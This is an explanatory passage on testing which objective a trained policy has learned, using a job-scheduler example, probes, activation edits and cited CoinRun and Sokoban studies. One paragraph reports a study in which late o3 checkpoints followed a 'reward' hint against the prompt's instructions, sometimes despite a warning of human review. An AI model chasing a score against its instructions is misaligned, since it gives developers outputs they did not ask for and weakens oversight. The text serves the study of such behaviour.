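The most direct check is to list the objectives the policy might have learned and build workloads on which those objectives require different actions. Suppose that, in the example with urgent and routine jobs, all the urgent jobs in training also came from queue A. A policy with a perfect training score might follow the stated reward, or it might always run urgent jobs first, the shortest job first, or jobs from queue A first, because all four rules lead to the same choice on every training pair.

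| Test pair | Stated reward | Urgent first | Shortest first | Queue A first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent, 10 min, queue B; routine, 2 min, queue A | Urgent | Urgent | Routine | Routine |
| Urgent, 10 min, queue A; routine, 2 min, queue B | Urgent | Urgent | Routine | Urgent |
| Urgent, 30 min, queue A; routine, 2 min, queue B | Routine | Urgent | Routine | Urgent |

Each rule produces a different pattern over the three pairs. In the last pair, the stated reward favours running the routine job first. That order loses 2 × 10 = 20 points, while running the urgent job first makes the routine job wait 30 minutes and loses 30 points.

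The same method can estimate a weight. If the tester gradually lengthens the urgent job, a policy that follows the stated reward should switch to the routine job at 20 minutes. A policy that switches at 8 minutes behaves as if the urgency weight were 4, because 8 × 1 equals 2 × 4. The designer can compare this estimate with the weight in the reward without training another policy. The calculation is more complicated in a busy queue because each choice also delays jobs that haven't arrived yet, so the tester may need an exact solver to find out what the stated reward requires.

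These tests can rule out candidates, but they can't prove that the remaining one is the policy's objective. The list might not include the right candidate. The policy might also follow the stated reward on pairs of jobs but do something else when 50 jobs are waiting. A 30-minute urgent job is so far outside this training data that the network's choice may be arbitrary, so it's worth testing many pairs with slightly different job lengths to see whether the choice switches at a consistent point.

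*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* applies a test of this kind to OpenAI's language model o3 and earlier versions from its training. The prompt instructs the model to give one answer, but a field labelled "reward" hints that a different answer, an odd number, will score higher. A checkpoint from late in capabilities training followed the hint more often than an earlier checkpoint or the released model did. It increasingly did so for labels such as "score" and "grade" too, but not for "cost" or "loss", where a high number would be bad. The late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when warned in the prompt that a human would review its reasoning if it broke the instructions.

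That is fairly strong evidence that training had made the model more responsive to hints about scoring, but it doesn't identify the model's objective. A model that pursues reward for its own sake would follow the hint, but so might one that pursues reward as a means to something else, or one that treats the hint as what the developers really want. The author's own reading of the results is "we can't tell what it is". Schedulers are easier to test because they have fewer inputs and don't reason about the tester, but testing still can't distinguish two objectives that call for the same action on every available test.

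### Decisions as well as averages

An average over realistic workloads can hide a wrong objective if the cases that reveal it are rare. Suppose one pair in 50 contains the new customer's jobs. The policy that sorts by length loses 2 points on each of the other 49 pairs and 20 on this one, for an average loss of 2.36. The best policy's average loss is 2.16. Variation between seeds could easily hide this 9% gap, even though the policy that sorts by length makes the wrong choice every time the new customer's jobs appear.

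In *CoinRun* (2023), a player trained with the coin at the right-hand end still got it in 59.13% of the test levels. This is weak evidence that the player was pursuing the coin, because a baseline player got it in 55.50%, and the researchers thought that better avoidance of monsters, lava and dead ends could explain the difference. When they looked at the player's behavior, they found that it moved straight past the coin. Another player, which had continued learning on the test levels without any reward information, turned back to collect the coin in a situation where the standard player stayed stuck.

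The tester can record every state in which the stated reward and a rival objective favor different actions, and count how often the policy's choice matches each. A scheduler's inputs are usually explicit numbers, so the tester can also change one input and hold the rest fixed. If switching a job's flag from routine to urgent raises the probability of choosing that job from 0.31 to only 0.32, the flag has almost no effect in that state, whereas a rise to 0.90 would show a large effect.

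Two schedules can differ at almost every step and still lead to the same waits, for example because they swap identical jobs, so a decision that differs from the best schedule isn't always a fault. A policy with the right objective can also make bad decisions by mistake. The tester should therefore look at how much each disagreement worsens the schedule, and at whether the losses fall on one kind of job.

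### Looking inside the network

A network's internal activations can show which information it uses, which may help predict what it will do on untested workloads. The usual first step is to train a probe, a simple model that predicts some quantity from the activations. For the urgent jobs, that quantity could be the urgency flag. The tester has to train the probe on workloads where urgency and length vary independently, because on the original training data a probe that detected only length would predict urgency perfectly.

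If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the flag, but the policy may not use it. To check, the tester can alter the activations so that they represent an urgent job as routine and see whether the scheduler's choice changes. If the probe fails, the network may have discarded the flag or may encode it in a form that a simple probe can't read.

Researchers have tested these methods on networks that learned by reinforcement learning to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Like a scheduler, the player has to consider how early moves limit later ones, because a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out. In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a network with no built-in search procedure. For each square, their probes could predict the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push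 a box off it. The network therefore represented parts of its route before it moved. When the researchers edited the activations to represent a different route, the network often followed it, which is good evidence that it used these representations to choose its moves.

Behaviour alone can be misleading evidence of a network's objective. In 2024, Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues found that a similar network often made redundant moves at the start of a level, although its reward penalised every step. These moves became less common when the researchers gave the network extra computation before its first move. It seems to have been using them to gain time for planning, which could increase its total reward. An observer who saw only the moves might wrongly conclude that the network had not learned to take the penalty into account. A scheduler with a similar recurrent network might pause before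 a difficult placement for the same reason, and a designer who saw only the idle time could wrongly decide that the weight on waiting was too low.

Finding a plan inside a network does not identify its objective. The Sokoban probes reveal the player's planned route, but the same route could result from trying to solve the puzzle, trying to get each box onto the nearest marked square, or following a habit that worked on the training levels. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers would need levels where each one predicts a different route. They could then check whether the internal plan changes along with the moves.
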